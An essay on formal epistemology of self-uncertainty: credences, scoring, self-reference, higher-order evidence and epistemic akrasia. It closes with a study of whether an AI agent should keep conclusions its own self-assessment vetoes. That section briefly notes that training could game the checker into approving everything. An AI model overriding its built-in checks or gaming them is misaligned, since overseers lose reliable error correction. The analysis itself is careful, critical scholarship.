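# Formal Models of a Learning Agent's Uncertainty About Itself and About Other Agents

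## Worlds, credences and learning: the basic tools

A learning agent has beliefs about the world and revises them as evidence comes in. It may also need beliefs about its own beliefs, about what it will think after more evidence or computation, and about other agents, some of whom have beliefs about it. Philosophers, logicians, game theorists and computer scientists have built formal models of all of these, often for unrelated reasons and in different notations. The models draw on the same few tools: possible worlds, probabilities over them, a rule for learning, a method for constructing self-referential sentences, and a few facts about computation and continuous functions.

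Suppose a forecasting program called Vane must print three probabilities on Thursday evening. The first is the probability that it will rain on Saturday (the rain question). The second is the probability that Vane's own Friday forecast of rain, made after it reads a barometer, will be above one half (the self question). The third is the probability that the Friday forecast from Squall, a different program that works from satellite images, will be above one half (the Squall question). The standard tools handle the rain question very well.

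### Possible worlds and knowledge

A possible world is one way things might be, described in as much detail as the problem requires. If only two facts matter, whether it rains on Saturday and whether the barometer falls on Friday, there are four worlds. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used possible worlds in 1962 to explain what knowledge claims mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the definition logicians still use: an agent knows a claim in a world *w* if the claim is true in every world compatible with the agent's information at *w*.

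On Friday Vane has read the barometer but has not seen Saturday's sky. If the barometer fell, two worlds remain possible, one wet and one dry, and if it held steady, the other two remain possible. Each pair is an information cell, a group of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. In the first cell, Vane knows that the barometer fell, because it fell in both worlds, but does not know that rain is coming, because one of the worlds is dry.

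Logicians write K*φ* for "the agent knows *φ*". K is an operator that turns one claim into another. The new claim is also true in some worlds and false in others, so K can apply to it too. KK*φ* means that the agent knows that it knows *φ*. In the falling cell, Vane knows that it knows that the barometer fell, and it knows that it does not know whether rain is coming. Two axioms generalise these facts. Under positive introspection (axiom 4), if the agent knows *φ*, it knows that it knows *φ*. Under negative introspection (axiom 5), if the agent does not know *φ*, it knows that it does not know *φ*.

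Both hold automatically when the cells divide the worlds without overlap, but they can fail otherwise. Axiom 4 requires the relation "leaves open" to be transitive, meaning that if *w* leaves *v* open and *v* leaves *u* open, then *w* leaves *u* open. An imprecise sensor can violate this requirement. Suppose Vane's barometer cannot separate neighbouring values, so that a true pressure of 1000 millibars leaves 999, 1000 and 1001 open. At 1000, Vane knows that the pressure is at most 1001. But 1001 is open, and at 1001 Vane would not know this, since 1002 would then be open too. So at 1000 Vane knows that the pressure is at most 1001 but does not know that it knows this.

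Axiom 5 requires that any two worlds left open by *w* also leave each other open. A program can violate this if it reacts to an alarm that rings only and always when it rains, but infers nothing from the alarm's silence. On a dry day, the program leaves both rain and no rain open, so it does not know that it is raining. But in the rainy world it leaves open, the alarm rings and the program does know. On the dry day, it therefore does not know that it does not know.

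Belief has its own operator and its own set of open worlds. Knowledge always leaves the actual world open, so whatever an agent knows is true, but an agent's beliefs may rule the actual world out. A common logic of belief keeps both introspection axioms and requires only that at least one world remain open, so that the beliefs are consistent.

"Knows" is a technical term here, and it demands much more than knowledge in the ordinary sense, as Moscati (2007) explains in *Interactive and Common Knowledge of Information Partitions*. The agent knows everything that is true in all worlds, including every logical truth. It also knows all the consequences of what it knows, so an agent that knows the axioms of a mathematical system knows every theorem. Under a property Moscati calls Immediacy, the agent at any world already knows each claim that holds throughout its cell, so the model does not distinguish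 between what the agent could work out and what it has worked out. For a program that takes time to compute, much of the interesting uncertainty is about things it could work out but has not yet.

### Credences, learning and scoring

Information cells only sort worlds into open and closed. To answer the rain question, Vane needs credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* names two core norms. Probabilism requires that the credences in the separate worlds be non-negative and sum to 1, and that the credence in any claim equal the sum of the credences in the worlds where it is true. Conditionalisation requires an agent who learns new evidence to set its credence in every world that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.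 The following numbers for Vane are invented.

| World | Thursday | Friday, if the barometer fell | Friday, if it held steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, barometer falls | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rain, barometer steady | 0.06 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Dry, barometer falls | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Dry, barometer steady | 0.54 | 0 | 0.90 |
| **Credence in rain** | **0.30** | **0.60** | **0.10** |

If the barometer falls, Vane's credences in the two steady worlds drop to zero, and its credences in the other two, 0.24 and 0.16, sum to 0.40. Dividing each by 0.40 gives 0.60 and 0.40. The ratio between them stays at three to two, which seems right because the evidence is true in both worlds and favours neither. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, motivates the rule with the idea that learning should reflect earlier suppositions. On Thursday, Vane already gave rain 0.60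 on the supposition that the barometer would fall. When it does fall on Friday, 0.60 becomes Vane's plain credence in rain.

The rule doesn't specify where the prior, the Thursday column, comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that after a hundred black ravens, some priors that satisfy both norms raise the credence that the next raven will be black and others lower it. Also, because the rule multiplies, a world that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so a learner whose prior excludes the truth never finds it. This does little harm with barometers but much more when learning about another learner, because it is hard to write down a prior that covers everything such a learner might do.

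The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability rules is about betting. Suppose Vane had credence 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain, and treated those numbers as fair prices. It would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not, so it would spend $105 to collect $100 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch Book. Logical induction, a much later theory of credences in mathematical claims, builds on a related betting test.

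Betting tests whether credences are consistent with each other, but a different tool is needed to measure their accuracy. The usual one comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) by Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting what they thought. For each occasion, the probability given to each outcome is compared with 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and the squared differences are added up. The score is the average of these sums over all occasions. Perfect forecasting scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. Brier's ten real forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who gave a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, so the real forecasts showed some skill in telling one occasion from another.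 The version most people now use, described in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, counts only the term for the event itself. It runs from 0 to 1, and for yes-or-no events it is half of Brier's original score.

Honesty pays under this score, and the proof takes one line. Let Vane's credence in rain be *p* and the number it prints be *q*. By Vane's own credences, the expected score in the one-term version is

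*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. With a credence of 0.60, reporting 0.60 gives an expected score of 0.24, and reporting 1 gives 0.40. Scoring rules with this feature are called "proper". Yates includes the logarithmic and spherical rules, as well as quadratic rules such as Brier's.

The proof assumes that *p* stays fixed while *q* varies. That assumption is safe for rain, which does not depend on forecasts, but not for Squall if Squall reads Vane's printout.

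### Sentences that refer to themselves

Vane can forecast both weather and mathematical claims, and some of the mathematical claims are about Vane itself. The diagonal lemma shows how to construct them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* proves the lemma in about a page.

Every formula of arithmetic can be given a code number. Putting a number into a formula's blank is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can describe it as an operation on code numbers. Arithmetic can also describe what programs do, and Vane is a program, so arithmetic can express the property of being a sentence to which Vane gives a credence below one half. For this or any other property of sentences that arithmetic can express, we can write a template with a blank *x*: "the sentence made by putting *x* into formula number *x* has the property". The template is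 itself a formula, so it has a code number, *k*. Putting *k* into its blank makes the sentence D, "the sentence made by putting *k* into formula number *k* has the property". Since formula number *k* is the template, the sentence that D describes is D itself, even though D doesn't contain the word "this". With the property about Vane, any theory with enough arithmetic proves that D is true exactly when Vane gives D a credence below one half.

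Vane now has no good credence to give D, which is false if Vane gives it one half or more and true if Vane gives it less. This is called diagonalisation, which means building a sentence or program that refers to a system's verdict on it and contradicts that verdict. No amount of evidence, about the weather or anything else, helps against it. Programs can do the same thing directly by quining, which Arbital's *Diagonal lemma* gives as the counterpart in computing. A quining program reproduces its own source code as part of its run and can then compute with it. A formal language can still work if it contains sentences about their own probabilities, but in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) has to let some sentences have only a range of values.

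### Computable and limit-computable

Could Vane answer the Squall question by simply running Squall? That works if Squall finishes. Whether an arbitrary program ever finishes is the halting problem, and it is not computable: no algorithm gives the right answer for every program after finitely many steps. (The proof is another diagonalisation. Given any supposed algorithm, write a program that looks up the verdict on itself and does the opposite.)

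The halting problem does meet a weaker standard. We can simulate Squall step by step, guessing "it never finishes" after each step and switching permanently to "it finishes" if it does. The guess changes at most once, and for every program it is eventually right. But a guess of "it never finishes" looks the same after a billion steps whether or not it is final. A quantity is limit-computable when some program's successive guesses converge to it, even if there is no way to tell how close the current guess is. Several of the idealised reasoners in this field are limit-computable but not computable, so someone who stops such a procedure partway cannot tell how accurate its current answer is.

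### Fixed points

D leaves Vane no correct answer, but a forecast that influences its own subject can still be correct. Suppose Vane prints a number *x* as the probability that Squall will announce "rain", and Squall reads *x* and then announces "rain" with probability 0.8 − 0.6*x*. If Vane prints 0.2, the true probability is 0.68, and if it prints 0.8, the true probability is 0.32. If it prints 0.5, the true probability is also 0.5, so the forecast is correct. A forecast that equals the probability it produces is called a fixed point.

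Let *f*(*x*) be the true probability when Vane prints *x*. If *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, at least one forecast must match the true probability once it is printed. The gap *f*(*x*) − *x* cannot be negative at *x* = 0, because probabilities are never below 0, and it cannot be positive at *x* = 1, because they are never above 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero at some *x* from 0 to 1, and there *f*(*x*) = *x*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to many forecasts at once.

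The theorem requires *f* to be continuous. If Squall announces "rain" for certain when *x* is below one half and never otherwise, *f* jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and skips the diagonal line on which any fixed point must lie. This is the sentence D again, in the form of a program. Replacing the jump with a steep slope, so that Squall's probability falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as *x* goes from 0.49 to 0.51, restores a fixed point at 0.5. Much of the work on self-reference consists of finding a principled way to introduce that slope, usually through randomisation or a little imprecision. The theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists. If Squall announces "rain" with probability exactly *x*, then every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and accuracy gives Vane no reason to print one rather than another.

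### What the standard model fixes in advance

The first tools together form the standard model, which consists of a set of worlds, a division of those worlds into cells, and one prior. The modeller writes down all three before anything happens. For the rain question, it gives 0.30.

The model also gives an answer to the self question, but the answer reflects only uncertainty about the barometer. Vane's Friday forecast will be 0.60 if the barometer falls and 0.10 if it does not, and Vane's credence that the barometer will fall is 0.40, so Vane should print 0.40. The prior and the updating rule are the same in all four worlds, and an agent in this model knows whatever is true in all worlds, so Vane is certain of its present credences and certain that it will conditionalise perfectly on Friday. The set contains no world where a bug makes Vane print 0.45, where Vane runs out of computing time,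 or where its Thursday credence in rain was really 0.35 and Vane misreported it. Someone who asks a learning system what it will say tomorrow usually wants to hear about possibilities like these, which the model excludes from the start.

The Squall question meets the same obstacle, though researchers disagree about whether it is one. If Squall has its own cells, set by what the satellite images show, Vane can be uncertain which cell Squall is in, but not what the cells are or how Squall turns an image into a forecast. The game theorist Robert Aumann, who brought this model into economics in 1976, held that agents' knowledge of one another's cells is already implicit in the model and not an extra assumption. Moscati finds Aumann's arguments debatable but accepts the conclusion, because the puzzle disappears once "knows" means what the operator means. *How canonical is the canonical model?*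 (1999) disputes Aumann's conclusion. It shows that, in the space of worlds built from everything the players' formulas can state, a vast number of different sets of cells fit those same formulas. On that view, treating one set as commonly known is a substantive assumption, made informally and from outside the model.

These positions are more similar than they seem, and neither helps Vane. If the formalism guarantees certainty about Squall's method, it cannot describe a program that has yet to learn that method.

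To represent uncertainty about beliefs, we can let an agent's credences vary from world to world. Its beliefs are then facts that it or another agent can be uncertain about. For one agent, this gives a probability frame, a set of worlds that each have a probability function. Heifetz and Mongin (1998) note that when every agent has its own mapping from worlds to probabilities, game theorists call the structure a type space. Introspection is an optional axiom in these models. Samet (2000), in *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities*, states it as the requirement that an agent be certain of its own probabilistic beliefs. Without this axiom, Vane can have a credence of 0.30 in rain and be unsure that 0.30 is its credence.

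## Being uncertain about one's own present credences

If Vane's credences depend on millions of parameters, there may be no register where it can look up a particular credence. Vane can then be as unsure of its own credence in rain as it is about rain itself, and a probability frame can represent both kinds of uncertainty.

An average can't in general replace the extra layer. Suppose Vane thinks its credence should be either 0.20 or 0.40, and finds the two equally likely. Averaging them would give 0.30, but settling on the average works in general only for agents that are already certain what their credence should be. Showing why requires a distinction that the word "credence" tends to obscure.

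### The credence one has and the credence one should have

Vane can be uncertain about what its credence is and about what it should be, given its evidence. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, represents the two credences with separate functions. C(*q*) is the credence an agent has in a claim *q*, and R(*q*), the right credence, is the credence its evidence supports (Dorst writes P for R). Both can vary from world to world, so an agent can be uncertain about either.

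Dorst uses his own paper as an example. Suppose he knows that his credence in its thesis is 0.70. He has been confident in the thesis of every paper he sat down to write, but his arguments have often turned out to be weaker than he thought, so he leaves open that his evidence supports only 0.60. He is certain of C but uncertain of R. Conversely, Vane might work out that the barometer data support 0.60 but not know whether the number that determines its printout is 0.60 or, because of a bug, 0.45.

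Haim Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher-Order Probabilities* (1986) also works with two functions, the agent's own probabilities and an expert's. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, describes the expert's probabilities as those of someone with maximal knowledge or rationality. The agent need not know them, but it defers to them conditionally. Given that the expert's probability for *q* is *n*, the agent's own probability for *q* is *n*. Suppose Vane gives 0.25 to the possibility that the expert's probability for rain is 0.80, and 0.75 to the possibility that it is 0.20. Deference then sets Vane's own credence at 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35. Averaging works here, but the expert is a separate party, and the rule also assumes that the expert has no doubts about which probabilities are the expert ones. Problems arise when the expert is the agent's own best self, who may have such doubts.

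### A frame with two worlds

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Dorst 2020) uses probability frames in which the probability function at each world gives the right credences for an agent in that world. One of its examples concerns an argument that may be good or bad. Good arguments usually look good, but the bad ones we come across have often survived because they look good too, so the evidence about an argument's quality depends partly on that quality.

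In a symmetrical version, Vane's rain model is sound in world *a* and has a bug in world *b*. Sound models look slightly better on inspection than buggy ones.

| | Right credence in *a* | Right credence in *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **At world *a*** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **At world *b*** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The claim "R(*a*) = 0.6" is true at *a* and false at *b*, so it is true in the same worlds as "the model is sound". So at *a*, Vane should be 0.6 confident that it should be 0.6 confident that its model is sound. Claims with more layers reduce in the same way to claims about which world is actual.

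Vane's case violates a natural rule called Rational Reflection, which says to have credence *n* in *q* given that the right credence in *q* is *n*. In symbols, R(*q* | R(*q*) = *n*) = *n*. The right credence in *a* is 0.6 only at *a*, so anyone who learns that it is 0.6 learns that *a* is the actual world, and should then have credence 1 in *a* instead of 0.6. Anyone who learns that it is 0.4 should have credence 0 instead of 0.4.

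Averaging fails for the same reason. At *a*, the expected value of the right credence is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but the right credence is 0.6. At *b*, the expected value is 0.48, but the right credence is 0.4.

Skipper's *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?* gives a short proof, due to the philosopher Adam Elga, that changing the numbers doesn't help. The proof applies Rational Reflection to the claim "π is right", where π is any function that the agent thinks might be the right one. Given that π is right, the probability that π is right is 1. Under Rational Reflection, this must equal the probability that π itself assigns to the claim. So every candidate must assign probability 1 to the claim that it is right, and an agent with the right credences has no uncertainty about what they are. Samet proved the matching result for averaging: if the right credence always equals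 the expected right credence, the agent must be certain that the right function assigns probability 1 to the claim that it is right.

### Two repairs

Under New Reflection, Elga's own repair from 2013, an agent's credences given that π is the right function should match the credences π would have after learning the same thing. In Vane's frame, learning that the function at *a* is the right one reveals *a*. Given that information, the agent and the function at *a* both assign *a* credence 1, so they agree.

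The rule lets us separate an agent's doubts about its evidence from what the evidence would support without them. In Dorst's model of his own paper, if his arguments are in fact good, he should be 0.75 confident that they are good and 0.25 confident that they are bad. With all doubts removed, the right credence in the thesis would be 0.80 if the arguments are good and 0.40 if they are bad. His credence in the thesis should therefore be 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. Averaging gives the right credence here, provided that we average the credences that would be right without the doubts.

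However, New Reflection permits some very strange agents. Dorst imagines two sycophants, Sybil and Phan, who share all their evidence. Sybil is 0.9 confident that Phan is the rational one, and Phan is 0.9 confident that Sybil is. If Sybil's credences are right, then she should be 0.9 confident in the claim "Phan is rational, and I ought to be 0.9 confident that he isn't." Learning whose credences are right would remove all uncertainty for both of them, so the frame satisfies New Reflection.

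Dorst's alternative, Trust, replaces exact values with thresholds: given that the right credence in *q* is at least *t*, have a credence of at least *t*. Full Trust requires this under every further supposition *r* as well, so that

R(*q* | *r* and R(*q* | *r*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Vane's frame passes. For a threshold *t* of 0.4 or less, the condition "R(*a*) ≥ *t*" holds in both worlds, so Vane learns nothing from it, and its credence in *a* is already at least 0.4. For a threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.6, the condition holds only in *a*, so the credence rises to 1. The same reasoning covers *b*, and if we suppose outright that one of the worlds is actual, there is nothing left to check. The sycophants' frame fails because, given that the right credence in "Phan is rational" is at least 0.9, Sybil must be the rational one, so the credence that Phan is rational should be 0.

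In any frame with two worlds, Trust holds exactly when the right credence in a claim is at least as high where the claim is true as where it is false. Trust is therefore weaker than Rational Reflection, because it allows uncertainty about the right credence, but stronger than New Reflection, because it also requires the evidence to point towards the truth.

### The unmarked clock

The philosopher Timothy Williamson devised a case that challenges all these rules. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point to any of twelve positions. Someone sets the hand at random, and you glance at it briefly. If the hand is at position *n*, your evidence leaves open *n* − 1, *n* and *n* + 1, and you have credence one third in each. The imprecise barometer in the previous section had the same structure.

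Suppose the hand is at 2. You should give one third each to 1, 2 and 3, so your credence that the position is odd should be two thirds. If the hand were at 1 or 3, that credence should be one third, because both neighbours of an odd position are even. The same pattern holds around the whole dial, so you can know before you look that your evidence will favour the wrong parity. If you plan to bet a dollar at even money on whichever parity the glance makes likelier, you will lose in all twelve positions, so you should pay not to look.

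New Reflection allows this because every position has its own probability function. Learning which function is right therefore reveals the position, and the rule holds for the same uninformative reason as with the sycophants. Trust rules it out, since the position is certainly even given that the right credence in "odd" is at least two thirds. Dorst shows that, among frames that come from conditioning a single prior on different evidence, Trust holds exactly when an agent should never expect free evidence to make its decisions worse.

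The clock may be a counterexample to Trust, or Trust may be a reason to reject this description of the clock. Some of the strangeness comes from dividing credence evenly among the three positions. Suppose the true position gets 0.6 and its neighbours get 0.2 each. The right credence in "odd" is then 0.6 when the position is odd and 0.4 when it is even, so your bets now win every time. But at 2 you should still be certain that the hand is at 1, 2 or 3, and only 0.6 confident that you should be certain of this. Trust forbids that too, so the problem lies in the sharp cutoff between the positions the glance rules out and those it leaves open.

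The distinction between C and R matters here too. If you could tell that your credences were spread over 1, 2 and 3, and were sure that they were the right ones, you could work out that the hand is at 2. The case therefore needs an agent who either cannot read its own credences or doubts that it responded correctly to what it saw. Either could plausibly be true of a person, and Williamson accepts the odd consequences. Dorst notes a related objection, that Trust excludes some frames philosophers have good reasons to want, in which we can't fully know what our evidence supports. He replies that Trust allows frames with the same structure as long as the probabilities are suitable.

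### Whether anyone should be uncertain about the right credence

Given results like these, we could ban uncertainty about R altogether, but Skipper gives an example in which this seems to make an agent dogmatic. Miss Modest believes, on excellent evidence, that she is more intelligent than average, and then reads that most people overrate themselves. If she had been certain that her credence was right, she could apparently dismiss the article as misleading in her case. But allowing the uncertainty also creates a problem. An agent might be 0.80 confident of something, 90% sure that this credence is right and 10% sure that the right credence is 0.60. It would then be certain that it was not underconfident and think that it might well be overconfident, yet keep its credence at 0.80.

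Skipper prefers certainty and argues that, properly understood, it would not justify Miss Modest in ignoring the article. This position requires a strong form of internalism, the view that an agent can always tell what its evidence supports.

Dorst uses disagreement to argue for the opposite view. In the example, two judges have heard the same case, share the same standards and can learn the truth only from the evidence. One of them learns that her colleague Judy is less confident than she is that the defendant is liable. If she were certain what the evidence supported, she would also be certain what it supported for Judy, and she would learn nothing more from Judy's actual opinion. So if she should change her confidence at all in response to Judy's opinion, she should already have been uncertain about the right credence.

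An internalist can reply that "should" has two senses. The judge may be unsure what an ideal reasoner would think but sure what she ought to think, given her limitations. Dorst answers that allowing for our limitations is difficult and that we often get it wrong. This seems right, and it applies at least as well to a program with a fixed limit on computing time, which would need to work out how much worse its shortcuts had made its credences.

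### Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

A doctor diagnoses an embolism, and then a colleague points out that the doctor has not slept for 36 hours. The doctor knows her credence in the diagnosis, but she is uncertain how far to rely on it and so how much she should lower it.

The obvious starting point is a principle that the philosopher David Christensen named self-respect in 2007:

C(*q* | C(*q*) = *x*) = *x*.

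Given that my credence in *q* is *x*, my credence in *q* should be *x*. This is van Fraassen's Reflection principle applied to present credences instead of future ones. It resembles Rational Reflection but behaves differently because it concerns the agent's actual credences, C, rather than the rational credences, R. A coherent agent that knows its own credences satisfies it automatically, because conditioning on something the agent is already certain of doesn't change its credences.

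The doctor seems to need to break the rule that a claim has probability x given that one's credence in it is x. Given that she is 0.9 confident of an embolism and is exhausted, an embolism looks less than 0.9 likely. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Roush's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a coherent agent has little room for such doubts. Suppose Vane, a coherent agent, has a credence above 0.99 in some claim and knows this. The probability it gives to "I am over 0.99 confident and I am wrong" is then its credence that the claim is false, which is below 0.01, so it cannot give even 5% to having made this sort of mistake. Vane could lower its credence in the claim first, but it is hard to say what its reason would be.

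Roush's solution is to bring in an objective probability, Pr, and with it a calibration curve, which records how often claims are true when the agent holds them with a given credence. Psychologists measure such curves in people and find that high confidence tends to be overconfidence. The recalibration formula is

C(*q* | C(*q*) = *x* and Pr(*q* | C(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*.

If it has rained on only 70% of the days when Vane's credence in rain was 0.90, then on the next such day Vane should lower that credence to 0.70. The formula assumes that credences should match known objective probabilities. It doesn't contradict self-respect, which doesn't cover cases where the condition includes this extra information.

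Few agents know their own curves, so Roush also gives a version for uncertain evidence. A pilot at 10,500 feet is 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel for fifty extra miles. She then remembers hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing. Say that half of the people at this altitude have it, so that she is 50% confident that her calculation is reliable. If it is unreliable, she has no idea how far off it is or in which direction, and Roush takes the average of the possibilities, which is 0.5. The new credence is

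0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

With a 70% chance of unreliability, her credence would be about 0.65. If it had started at 0.70, a 50% chance of unreliability would have lowered it only to 0.60.

The result depends heavily on the fallback value of 0.5, which suits only some questions. Suppose a calculation has ten possible answers, and the pilot gives 0.91 to one of them and 0.01 to each of the others. Applying the same recipe to each answer would give 0.705 to the favourite and 0.255 to each of the other nine, which add up to 3 rather than 1. The formula only combines a credence, a doubt and a fallback, so the fallback credences have to come from whatever she knows independently of the suspect calculation. Roush does this in another example, where a friend works out that everyone at dinner owes $500. That answer is so improbable on other grounds that the friend's confidence hardly matters.

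Roush's method uses only reliability, meaning how well credences of this kind match the facts. Dorst points out that credences can be rational without being reliable, as when someone trusts a textbook that happens to be full of fabrications. Reliability and rationality usually go together, but the debate about epistemic akrasia depends on cases where one might occur without the other.

### Believing what one judges unjustified

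An agent is epistemically akratic when it believes something and also believes that its evidence does not justify that belief. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes an AI agent that inspects a software library and concludes, by a sound inference, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record finds no particular error but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. This time the warning is mistaken. The agent accepts the warning and judges that its conclusion is unjustified, but continues to believe it.

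Philosophers disagree about which attitude, if either, the agent should give up. On defeat views, the warning removes the justification the code provided, so the agent should drop its conclusion. On the right-reason view, which Michael Titelbaum defends, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so the agent should keep the conclusion and reject the judgment that it is unjustified. On level-splitting views, the code can still justify the conclusion while the warning justifies that judgment, and the agent may keep both. So even if we accept a ban on akrasia, it doesn't tell the agent which attitude to give up.

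The main objection to level-splitting is that it seems to allow a bad argument. An agent that believes both "the function is exploitable" and "my evidence doesn't support that" can infer that its evidence happens to be misleading this time. It could then rely on its own reasoning to dismiss every warning about that reasoning.

In probability frames, any uncertainty about the right credence brings a mild form of akrasia. At world *a* in Vane's frame, the right credence in *a* is 0.6, but the expected right credence is only 0.52. Dorst concludes that if such uncertainty can be rational, so can this kind of akrasia. Trust is then a possible boundary between rational and irrational akrasia, since it permits the gap between 0.6 and 0.52 but forbids being confident of "*q*, but I should not be confident of *q*".

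Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, defends a bolder kind of modesty. He starts from the view that rational credences should reflect evidence of one's own fallibility. Able philosophers dispute this view, so anyone who follows it should have doubts about it. In his example, a beginning student named Modini follows it. She is 0.95 confident in two-boxing, one of the rival answers to Newcomb's problem in decision theory, but drops to 0.75 when she learns how many experts disagree. Later some senior students, whom she has reason to trust on philosophical questions, persuade her that rational people ignore evidence of their own fallibility. She keeps her credence at 0.75 even though she now thinks it is irrational.

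The usual defence of Modini is that she would rather be accurate than rational. Christensen used to defend akrasia this way, but he now argues that the defence isn't general enough. Suppose the same students persuade another beginner, Armod, that inaccuracy is the distance between a credence and the truth. If Armod's credence is 0.75, he expects it to miss by 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, and he expects 0.95 to miss by only 0.275. So he expects 0.95, the credence he thinks rational, to be more accurate as well. (A Brier score would favour 0.75, at 0.1875 against 0.2275, but Armod has been persuaded to reject Brier scores.) By the same distance measure, however, someone with 0.60 confidence that a biased coin will land heads would minimize expected inaccuracy by becoming certain, and nobody thinks they should. Armod's 0.75 seems as reasonable as Modini's, even though the accuracy defence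 doesn't cover it.

So Christensen drops the appeal to accuracy. Evidence that a belief is irrational usually matters because it is also evidence of something else, such as an arithmetic error or a bias. A hypoxic person who keeps full confidence in a sum makes a mistake even if he has no concept of rationality. Armod's evidence, by contrast, shows only that his credence breaks a rule he now wrongly takes to define rationality, and breaking that rule is not evidence that he is wrong about two-boxing.

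This seems a good account of why ordinary akrasia is bad, but it does not refute the right-reason view. Christensen agrees that "*q*, and it is irrational for me to believe *q*" can be rational to believe only if its second half is false. His case requires that Modini and Armod be rational in accepting a false theory of rationality. Titelbaum would deny that they are, and the examples do not show that he is wrong.

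### Agolli's argument about artificial agents

Agolli asks the more practical question of whether building a veto into an AI agent would make it better at correcting its mistakes. The veto is a rule that withdraws any conclusion the agent's own self-assessment rejects. Here is the argument that it might make the agent worse at correcting them.

1. An agent that cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones does best to defer to a source of warnings that is usually right. Agolli grants this, and it is the strongest case for the veto.
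2. In some artificial agents, the process that keeps or drops conclusions could use an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound.
3. The process that judges whether those conclusions are justified could lack access to that signal, and to any record of how well the agent's decisions to keep conclusions have turned out.
4. The signal could be good enough that keeping conclusions when it is present beats dropping everything the self-assessment rejects.
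5. An agent like this does better by keeping some conclusions that it judges to be unjustified.

Agolli supports the fourth premise with an invented example. Suppose 1,000 conclusions have each drawn a warning, and 100 of them came from sound reasoning and 900 from faulty reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping a faulty one scores −1, and dropping either scores 0, so keeping everything scores −800 and dropping everything scores 0. Suppose also that the signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the faulty ones. Keeping only the conclusions with the signal retains 95 sound and 45 faulty ones, for a score of 50. The self-assessment has no access to the signal. It relies on its own cue, such as a fallible check of the disputed step, and approves a conclusion when that cue is present.

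| Signal | Cue | Sound | Faulty | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keep | Approve |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keep | Reject |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Drop | Approve |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Drop | Reject |

The veto acts only on the second row, where it removes 57 sound conclusions along with 44 faulty ones, and the score falls from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, only 20 more than if it rejected everything, and it is wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent. We therefore can't infer from a checker's overall record how it performs on the cases where it disagrees with the process it checks.

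Disagreement between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment also does not show which one to fix. Agolli also describes an auditing agent that thinks an invoice was paid twice because two entries share an identifier, in a ledger where identifiers often repeat. Its self-assessment is rightly negative, and the agent should withdraw the conclusion. Training that rewards agreement could improve either agent, or could just make the self-assessment positive for whatever the agent keeps. Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should trigger a check, and should force withdrawal only where there is evidence that withdrawal helps. In the table, nearly half of the disputed conclusions are faulty, against one in 39 of the approved ones, so checking only the disputed ones is worthwhile if the check takes little effort.

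Akrasia is only second best here. If the self-assessment could take into account either the signal or the agent's track record, it would support all 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, so the conflict would disappear and the score would stay at 50.

The example's arithmetic is correct. Whether any real system resembles it depends on whether the second and third premises hold, and whether a real signal is strong enough to satisfy the fourth. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained classifiers to detect a language model's wrong answers from its internal states. On one dataset, a classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the model itself scored 0.74. So the model's internal states contained information about its errors that its reports did not fully reflect.

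A signal of that quality might not be enough. With nine faulty conclusions for every sound one, the signal must be more than nine times as common in sound cases as in faulty ones. Agolli's imaginary signal is nineteen times as common. A simple on-off signal that was right 85% of the time in both kinds of case would also score 0.85 on Orgad's scale, but it would be less than six times as common in sound cases. It would keep 85 sound conclusions and 135 faulty ones, for a score of −50, which would support the veto's defenders. A graded signal could do better with a stricter cut-off. If its values followed two equal bell curves, the best cut-off would keep about 22 sound conclusions and 12 faulty ones, for a gain of about 11 points, compared with 50 in Agolli's example, so the argument could still hold, but only narrowly.

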